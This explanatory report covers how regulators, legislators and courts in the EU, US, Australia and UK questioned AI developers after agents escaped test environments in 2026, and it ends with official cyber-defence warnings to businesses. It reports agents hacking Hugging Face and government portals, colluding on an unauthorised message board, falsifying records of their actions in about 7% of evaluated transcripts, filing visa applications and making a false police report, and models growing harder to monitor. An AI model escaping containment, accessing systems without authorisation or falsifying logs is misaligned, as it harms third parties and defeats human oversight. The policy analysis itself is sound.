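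On the same day, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August requests covered the same topics, so she was probably referring to those rather than to new ones.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office sent the requests on the scientific panel's advice. If this refers to the panel's special meeting on 9 October, the order is wrong, because the AI Office had sent the requests more than six weeks earlier.

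At that meeting, Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico. The European Commission says the agenda included loss of control, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to develop better AI).

None of this amounted to a formal investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Portuguese journalists asked Virkkunen on 9 November what might come next. She said that the first actions are always requests for information and that it is "also possible" to start investigations. Her wording implies that none had begun by then.

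### The November questions

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias and three other Portuguese outlets that the office had asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices.

A Commission spokesperson later added that the companies had to explain how they had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security measures. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these details from an article by Maximilian Henning for the news outlet Rapporteur.

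The Commission's first question was how many incidents there had been. It was still asking this more than three months after Anthropic and OpenAI made their first statements. By then, both companies had published long accounts of the July attacks, and the Commission had held talks with them, received their reports and sent its August requests. It may have distrusted the published accounts, but a simpler explanation is that new cases kept appearing. Punto Informatico lists targets in Europe, Australia and the United States.

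### What the Commission has received

By 9 November the Commission had replies from all the companies that received the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing them. Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents as the Act requires. The Commission has not published the replies or the incident reports, so outsiders can't judge how complete they are.

The reports had gaps, including cases that the Commission learned of from the press. Virkkunen attributed these gaps to companies not always knowing what their agents were doing. Other explanations are possible. A company may have known about an incident but judged it too minor to report, or it may have believed that the Act didn't cover a test.

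The rules could support the first of these judgements. Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias that companies must always report "any incident", but the duty in Article 55 covers only serious incidents. If an agent logged into an outside account and left without changing anything, a developer could reasonably argue that the incident was not serious enough to report. Press coverage of a case that was not reported to the Commission is therefore weak evidence that the developer broke the rules until the details are known.

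By early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, a finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the Act, or a fine. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents businesses and civil society, on its enforcement work, according to Uuk. The scientific panel met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 1 December EU ministers discussed a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Such a diplomatic agreement would not decide the two companies' cases.

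Some AI policy organisations want the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for this in an open letter to EU leaders, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell.

Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Euronews in August that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover risks to fundamental rights and society. The AI Office has about ten sets of safety answers and at least twenty on copyright to read, so it has to choose where to put its staff. But the incidents gave it unusually concrete evidence that safety measures had failed, and it would have been odd to give those incidents low priority.

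### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The attacks took place during the companies' tests, and lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to Constantin. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to penalise the conduct it has been asking about.

The Act's text strongly supports the lawyers' reading. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion, and under recital 97 the duties for these models should apply once they are on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, so on this reading the Act's rules for general-purpose models would never have applied to it.

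A Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico, which quotes the statement, calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and the companies.

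The Act doesn't clearly contain that rule. A company whose model escapes hasn't supplied the model to anyone, so it hasn't placed it on the market. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include effects on the EU market, but that definition covers which dangers a developer must deal with, not when its duties begin.

The Commission could instead rely on the end of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a limit that Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions in its account of the dispute. But Article 3 defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition does not fit an accidental escape that the developer was trying to prevent very well, even though an agent that attacks a company's live systems is certainly operating in the real world.

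Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because its mention of risks from a model's development would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything before release. Recital 114 also says that providers should evaluate models, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A developer can answer that it must meet these requirements by the time it releases a model, and that they never apply to a model it does not release.

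Article 2(8) no longer excludes tests of a model once its developer has placed it on the EU market. The July attacks involved named products, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, as well as unreleased research models. A court would have to check whether each product was tested before or after its release in the EU.

The Commission's practice is to treat all versions from one large training run as the same model, though this doesn't bind a court. This suggests that a version without its usual safeguards is the same model as the one the developer sells, although the developer might argue otherwise. The same approach could cover an unreleased prototype if the developer built it from a model already on the market.

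Where the damage occurred may also matter, because the official's argument requires an effect on the EU market. That gives the Commission a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to ask which incidents happened in Europe.

The Commission may get the information it wants without winning this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and the Act requires them to protect and monitor those models. An escape from a test environment is evidence of how well a company's security works, even if the escaped model was a prototype. The Commission can argue that it needs the information to assess whether the models on sale comply with the Act, which is the condition Article 91 sets. It would find it harder to fine a company for the escape itself.

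### What can a request reveal if the developer doesn't know?

The Commission learns very little from a developer's honest answer that it knows of no breaches if the developer hasn't searched its records. But a request can prompt that search, which can be quick. Anthropic began searching in July and had found all three breaches by the next day. A formal question about unauthorised access might have prompted the same search earlier.

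A search for incidents can find only those within its scope. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations, and METR and Redwood Research examined one week of events at OpenAI. A review of tests does not cover agents that employees use for ordinary programming or that customers run themselves. The AI Office therefore needs to know which records a company searched, for what period and by what method. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a company that reports five incidents has worse security than one that reports none, or only searched more thoroughly.

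The Commission can also ask about things a developer should know regardless of any incident, such as which test environments are connected to the internet, how long it keeps records, what triggers an alarm and who reads the alerts. The August questions on monitoring and secure environments were partly of this kind. A company that answers them badly may have undetected incidents, and the Commission would have grounds to look further.

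The organisations that the models attacked may hold evidence that the developer lacks. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by its intruder, according to Hardwareluxx. Article 91 allows the Commission to question only model developers, but a victim can share its records voluntarily, and the Commission can compare them with the developer's account. This won't catch everything, because the Anthropic models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, and a victim may mistake such an entry for an ordinary login.

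Records are also less useful if they are hard to interpret. Anthropic could tell that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real target because the model wrote this in its reasoning. If future models reveal less of their reasoning, developers may still see what an agent did but find it harder to tell whether the agent was confused or knowingly went beyond the test. This is one reason the Commission's November question about models becoming harder to monitor deserves attention.

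Besides written questions and its whistleblower channel, the Commission has reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to Fortune. An engineer may know that a test environment is poorly isolated long before the problem appears in an official report. The open letter to EU leaders calls for more independent checking, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

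Until then, the most useful answers may be those that describe how a company searched for incidents. If a developer reported none without ever checking its records, the Commission would have a good case for negligence.

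## What have national governments asked developers?

The European Commission could question developers under a law written for general-purpose models. Officials in the United States and Australia had no such law, so they used existing powers after the attacks of 2026. US officials opened consumer-protection investigations, served subpoenas and wrote letters, while an Australian parliamentary committee held a public hearing.

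The way an official requests information affects what they can ask. A consumer-protection agency has to look for misleading claims or harm to consumers, even if it mainly wants to know how an agent got out of its test environment. A senator can ask about anything in a letter, but the company can decline to answer.

### The Federal Trade Commission

On 30 September 2026 a senior official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. A day earlier, leading technology executives had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC had started its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

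The FTC's investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which helped analyse the Hugging Face attack, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026). METR doesn't sell AI models to the public, so the FTC is probably interested in it as a witness.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a "civil investigative demand", a kind of subpoena that the agency can issue under Section 20 of the FTC Act without asking a judge. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order it to, and the company risks a penalty if it disobeys the court. The European Commission can fine a developer without first getting a court order.

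The FTC can also compel companies to provide information for general studies, under Section 6(b) of the same Act. In January 2024 it used this power to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships in AI, and gave them 45 days to respond. A civil investigative demand is more serious for the recipient, because the agency uses it to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit.

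The two demands ran to more than 50 pages each. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Marketing materials are relevant because the FTC's authority here covers "unfair" and "deceptive" practices. If a company told customers that it tested its models under strict control, and its internal records show otherwise, the FTC could argue that the company deceived them.

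An unfairness case would be harder because the FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. The known victims of the summer's attacks were mostly companies and public bodies, and some had no dealings with the developer.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the records showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae. OpenAI has described the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both descriptions can be partly right, because an agent told to do well on a test may try to improve its score by breaking into another company, which nobody asked it to do. The difference may not matter much for consumer law, since the company chose to run the test either way.

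On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, connects this with a warning Anthropic gave investors the same day that the government would probably continue to give it disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is weak. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies.

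The executives would normally testify to FTC staff in private. CBS News reported that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, but this looks like a mistake, since Congress summons its own witnesses. By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had not given a date for the testimony. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless the FTC sues or reaches a settlement.

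### Letters from Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter about the Hugging Face attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He asked 16 questions and requested records of how OpenAI handles rogue AI activity, with a deadline of 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal joined the request, according to WSHU's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026).

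The letter's deadline had no legal force, because a Senate committee can compel a company to produce documents only by subpoena.

Hawley relied heavily on analysis by METR and Redwood Research. Their researchers found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their actions, although METR described this as small-scale.

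METR also disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring system worked, not to get the solutions.

Hawley's most serious accusation is that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The METR analysis doesn't establish this, because it did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. According to WSHU, OpenAI's own technical report says the company missed several warning signs and discovered them only after the breach. A system may well have recorded a warning that nobody read. To find out whether OpenAI knew, Hawley would need records of who received each alert and what they did about it, and he has asked for internal records of this kind.

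Hawley also complained, reasonably, that the outside researchers could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted details about it. OpenAI responded publicly that it had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). This gave Hawley little of what he wanted, since he was asking for what the published material left out.

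In a separate request, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. Specialists at those agencies could probably make better use of technical records than a Senate office could, but his letter couldn't compel OpenAI to provide those records either.

### State attorneys general

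Each US state has an attorney general who can enforce its consumer-protection law. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reports that on 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's first statement, 15 Republican attorneys general told Altman to preserve evidence about the attack.

A letter like this would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it hadn't expected a lawsuit. Once a US company expects one, it must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for failing to do so. The letter doesn't oblige the company to hand anything over.

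The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model involved in July. That is misleading, because the model was a prototype that was never available to the public. The distinction could matter in court, since consumer-protection law applies more easily to a product on sale than to an experiment.

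In September, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said his state would join a multistate investigation of OpenAI. At the end of that month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). California law requires recipients to comply with such a subpoena, but the state must go to court to enforce it if they refuse.

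Bonta sought information about the attack on Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents and risks. He also wanted to establish whether a developer is legally responsible when its agent does something unintended, according to Tom's Hardware (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

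Bonta sued about seven weeks later, on 16 November. In his complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

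OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. It also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

No court has tested Bonta's account, and some of the gaps may be innocent. In early October OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for incidents, so it may not have known the answers to every question. But this doesn't explain the redactions, because OpenAI had already sent those messages to people outside the company and presumably had the full text.

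In the lawsuit, Bonta claims that OpenAI created a "public nuisance", meaning a danger to the community at large, and broke a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He argues in particular that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

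If the case goes ahead, Bonta may get the information that he didn't get through the subpoena. Each side in a US civil case can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, and a judge settles disputes about what they must disclose. OpenAI can use the same process to test the state's claims. But a large case can take years.

OpenAI faces other state cases less related to information requests. Eight states sued it in October over alleged harm to children and other ChatGPT users, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it.

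### The White House's demand for incident reports

The FTC, Hawley and Bonta all asked about past events. In October the White House told developers to report new incidents without waiting to be asked. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and Ferguson is a co-chair.

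The demand followed incidents that Anthropic found in late September. During testing, its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News's *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them, and the agents did not compromise its systems. A model had also reported a fictitious killing to the police in Philadelphia.

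These incidents are useful to consider alongside the summer cases because the agents caused trouble without breaking into anything. A duty to report only "breaches" might have missed them.

The Force said that notifying the people affected and repairing the damage "is not optional", and that it would not tolerate late reports. But RMF24 pointed out in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that the Force did not say what penalties a company would face. A presidential task force can't create a fine by issuing a statement, so the government would need an existing law that covers the conduct or a new one from Congress.

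Clayton's remarks suggest that the matter was still open. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October he described mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering. The Force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations. Companies still have good reasons to comply in the meantime, including that they depend on the government's goodwill and that Ferguson's agency is already investigating them.

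In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill would legally require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. They could add details after the first report. Developers would have to report attempts to evade human oversight even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the escape from OpenAI's test environment.

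Moran said that the US had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong. That is a fair description of federal law. California has required large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but defines them narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that steals credentials and hurts nobody would not count under that rule.

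### Australia: the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and did not reach personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

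Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

#### What the hearing produced

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney after Altman declined to attend. Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses, but they can do little to enforce a summons against someone who stays in California.

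Kwon apologised and said the delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He accepted that neither explanation was good enough, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

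The hearing was fairly productive, given that it had little power over its main witness. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify victims even when it had only partial information. He said the company was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. These claims are OpenAI's own, but New South Wales can check at least the last one against its records.

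Kwon also sensibly suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, although the advice was awkward coming from him.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The search was much wider than the one Anthropic made in July.

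#### Did Australian law require OpenAI to report the breach?

After the breach the government set up a taskforce to investigate and began to consider whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Several existing laws deal with cyber incidents, but none of them clearly required OpenAI to tell the government:

- The Privacy Act requires organisations to report certain breaches of personal information that they hold. If OpenAI is right that the files contained no personal records, this duty doesn't apply. If it did apply, it would fall mainly on Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
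- The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of important services to report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, and less serious ones within 72 hours. It is doubtful whether a statistics portal counts, and the operator didn't know about the breach.
- The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires many businesses to report ransom payments. Nobody demanded a ransom here.
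- The Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but it doesn't require the intruder to own up. A prosecutor would also have to prove intention and knowledge, which is difficult if no person at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing.

The reporting laws are based on the assumption that the victim will notice an attack and the attacker will keep quiet. In the Medicare case, only the company responsible for the intrusion knew about it. The company was legitimate and willing to report it, but no law specified whom it should contact or how quickly.

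The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon said that OpenAI would welcome it. A company in OpenAI's position benefits from a clear rule, which lets it show that it complied with the law.

#### How much difference would a deadline have made?

It took 84 days for news of the breach to reach the Australian government. OpenAI has said only that it learned of the breach in August, so the delay divides differently depending on the day:

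| OpenAI learned of the breach on | Days before OpenAI knew | Days before it told Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 44 | 40 |
| 31 August | 74 | 10 |

A rule like the five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice would have removed between 5 and 35 days of the delay. That would help, especially if an intruder has left a system open to others. But in both cases OpenAI took longer to discover the breach than it took to tell the government once it knew, so an effective law would also have to require developers to search their records.

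The law would also have to specify who must receive the report. Under Moran's bill, for example, OpenAI would have reported a breach like this to the US Department of Commerce, but Australia would still have depended on OpenAI or the US government to inform it.

### The United Kingdom and EU member states

No UK statute compels a frontier developer to answer the government's questions about a model. Ministers can write to a company or meet its executives, and AISI can ask technical questions as part of the testing that developers allow. Some regulators have limited powers. The Information Commissioner, for instance, can demand information from a company if an incident involves personal data, but could not use this power for a breach like the one at Medicare if the files contained no personal data.

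A House of Commons committee can question developers in public. It can invite executives to give evidence and summon people who are in the UK, but it has little power over people abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg declined repeated invitations from a committee investigating Facebook, though the committee did obtain internal Facebook documents that year from an American businessman who was visiting London. Committees can more easily question a developer that has a large London office, although the staff there may not know much about tests run in California.

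The AI Act applies in Germany and France, but it reserves enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models to the European Commission, so national authorities can't request information under Article 91 themselves. They can ask a developer to cooperate voluntarily, use their powers under other laws, or ask the Commission to act.

### How the requests compare

| Who asked | Legal basis | Was an answer compulsory? | Subject | Published result |
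|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Section 20 of the FTC Act | Yes, but a court must enforce it | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | No findings or formal action by 4 November |
| Senator Hawley | Senate subcommittee's oversight role | No, without a subpoena | OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's statement pointing to its earlier report |
| 15 state attorneys general | State law-enforcement role | No answer required, but destroying evidence could bring court penalties | Preservation of records about the attack | Announcements by the states |
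| California's attorney general | State investigative subpoena | Yes, but a court must enforce it | OpenAI's cyber incidents and risks | Lawsuit of 16 November, with untested allegations |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Statement by a presidential task force | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalty | Immediate notice of incidents and repair of damage | The statement; recommendations due by 1 February 2027 |
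| Australian parliamentary committee | Parliamentary inquiry | Not in practice for executives abroad | Breaches of Australian government websites | Public testimony and an apology |
| UK ministers and AISI | No statute specific to frontier models | No | Model safety and testing | At the discretion of the government and the developer |

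## What do official warnings to businesses say?

While some officials were asking developers about past attacks, others were telling businesses and public bodies to prepare for new ones. Five warnings from April to December 2026 stand out:

- On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the UK technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote an open letter to business leaders.
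- On 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement. These countries share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes.
- In November, the NCSC published its annual review and warned of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.
- On 13 November, the FBI issued a "FLASH" alert, its format for urgent technical warnings, about a hacking tool called ARTEX.
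- On 1 December, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, published a blog post about AISI's latest tests.

Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, points out that British ministers sent their letter two days after AISI published its tests of the model, and that few governments have ever reacted so fast to a development in frontier AI.

### Claims about speed

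The warnings all discuss speed, but not always the speed of the same thing. *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) focuses on how quickly the models improve. It cites AISI's assessment that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, up from every eight months previously. At that pace, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the old pace. The ministers didn't explain exactly what was doubling, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for growth in the number of attacks.

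In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) wrote that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, but they gave no figures. According to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*, the NCSC had already made this claim in May 2025, when it said that the time had fallen to days and could shrink to hours.

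The FBI warned that in some incidents, attackers using ARTEX took less than three hours to get from first targeting an organisation to privileged access, the kind of control an administrator has, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026). These were presumably the fastest cases, so a business can learn little from them about the typical attack.

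Defenders need both measurements because the time from discovery to exploitation determines how quickly they have to patch. The time an intruder needs inside a network determines how quickly they have to notice the intrusion, so a company that patches within a day may still need someone to respond to alarms at night.

ARTEX began as a tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that ARTEX splits an operator's instructions into tasks for several AI agents, which run on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. KSL's *Expert* reports that the FBI called it "super intelligence-powered", though it relies on ordinary commercial models.

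Most of the alert was more measured. The FBI said that one ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also mentioned more than 2,250 organisations in connection with a compromised backup service, but IBTimes UK stresses that this figure reflects attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. According to TRT Haber's *FBI*, an FBI official later said that ARTEX did not appear to be behind a series of recent outages, including the one at the National Security Agency.

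In December, Haigh said that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences without human help. He called this a significant step up, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), but cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

### What the authors predict

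Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year, and expected other developers to follow Anthropic. Both predictions look right so far, because by December OpenAI's models had passed a much harder AISI test than the one Mythos took in April.

In the best-known line of the June statement, the agency heads wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months". They had just predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. This timeline is harder to check because they named no event that would show the prediction had come true. Later in the statement, they made the more practical point that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. A business can act on that by reviewing its risk assessment more than once a year.

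In May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, forecast a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI exposed problems that companies had put off fixing, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The surge in newly published flaws in October and November suggests the wave has arrived, but doesn't show how many of those flaws AI found.

Some agencies also predicted who would get these capabilities. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, warned in April that it was no longer safe to assume hostile actors would be many months behind the frontier. It cited researchers who had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find when somebody has already found it.

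Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, gave a related warning to members of parliament in a closed meeting in May. She said Chinese companies such as Alibaba seemed close to having models like Mythos, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, which cites Politico. She also said that no EU or national authority had tested Mythos, so her agency depended on what its British and American counterparts had learned.

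#### Attacks on critical infrastructure within two years

The NCSC's November forecast is the most alarming, but its meaning depends on the wording. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that infrastructure is likely to "fall victim" to repeated attacks, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. A power company can face an attack and repel it, so the headline could prove correct even if no attack caused a blackout.

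The forecast is still stronger than the one the NCSC made in 2025, when it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences didn't keep up. The agency uses the British intelligence community's probability scale for every prediction, according to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat*. On that scale, "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50% and "likely" means roughly 55 to 75%.

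If "likely" was the NCSC's own word in November, the agency had become more confident. But it was also predicting attacks instead of greater vulnerability, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, also sounded more worried by the end of the year. In April, according to Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, he did not yet consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more vulnerabilities but no new kinds of attack. By November he was talking about a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, as quoted in Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. He still thought AI had not led to new kinds of attack.

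In December the NCSC warned that some UK businesses' networks could be open to compromise and advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### The advice in practice

Kendall and Jarvis asked business leaders to discuss cyber security at board level, get Cyber Essentials certification, follow the NCSC's advice and sign up to its Early Warning service. The Five Eyes agencies, the FBI and Haigh gave more technical recommendations, which overlap a good deal.

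#### Board responsibility

The ministers wanted any board that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting and regularly after that. They recommended the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, which sets out what directors should ensure, and suggested the NCSC's simpler Cyber Action Toolkit for small firms.

Directors control the budget and decide which risks the company accepts, but they don't need to understand exploits. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* lists questions they can ask, including what the company learned from its last incident rehearsal and how it can be sure of its suppliers' security.

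Who may shut a system down is probably the most valuable decision a board can make in advance, because a security team that has to act within hours can't wait for a meeting about lost sales.

#### Fewer systems on the internet

A system that outsiders can't reach is much harder to attack. Haigh advised organisations to know which of their systems are connected to the internet and who owns them, and to remove internet access from any that don't need it. Employees can reach those that do through a virtual private network (VPN), which checks who they are before letting them in.

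In *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, NCSC New Zealand considers this especially important for administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial control equipment. The FBI pointed to places that companies tend to protect less well, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps and connections to other firms' software. ARTEX can look for these automatically, and attackers have used it to get into a large company through a less secure partner.

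#### Patching within hours

In April, the Dutch cyber agency said that patching delays of days or weeks no longer suited the threat, according to Techzine's *Dutch government warns against controversial Anthropic Mythos model*. Kendall and Jarvis set no deadline that month, but by December Haigh was telling organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

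Most businesses still take weeks, and even the hosting companies that handled the PHP flaws well needed about two days.

Firms could update faster by following Whitehouse's advice from May. He recommended automatic updates wherever possible and "hot patching", which repairs software without restarting it. A firm that can't update everything at once should start with the systems that face the internet and work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*.

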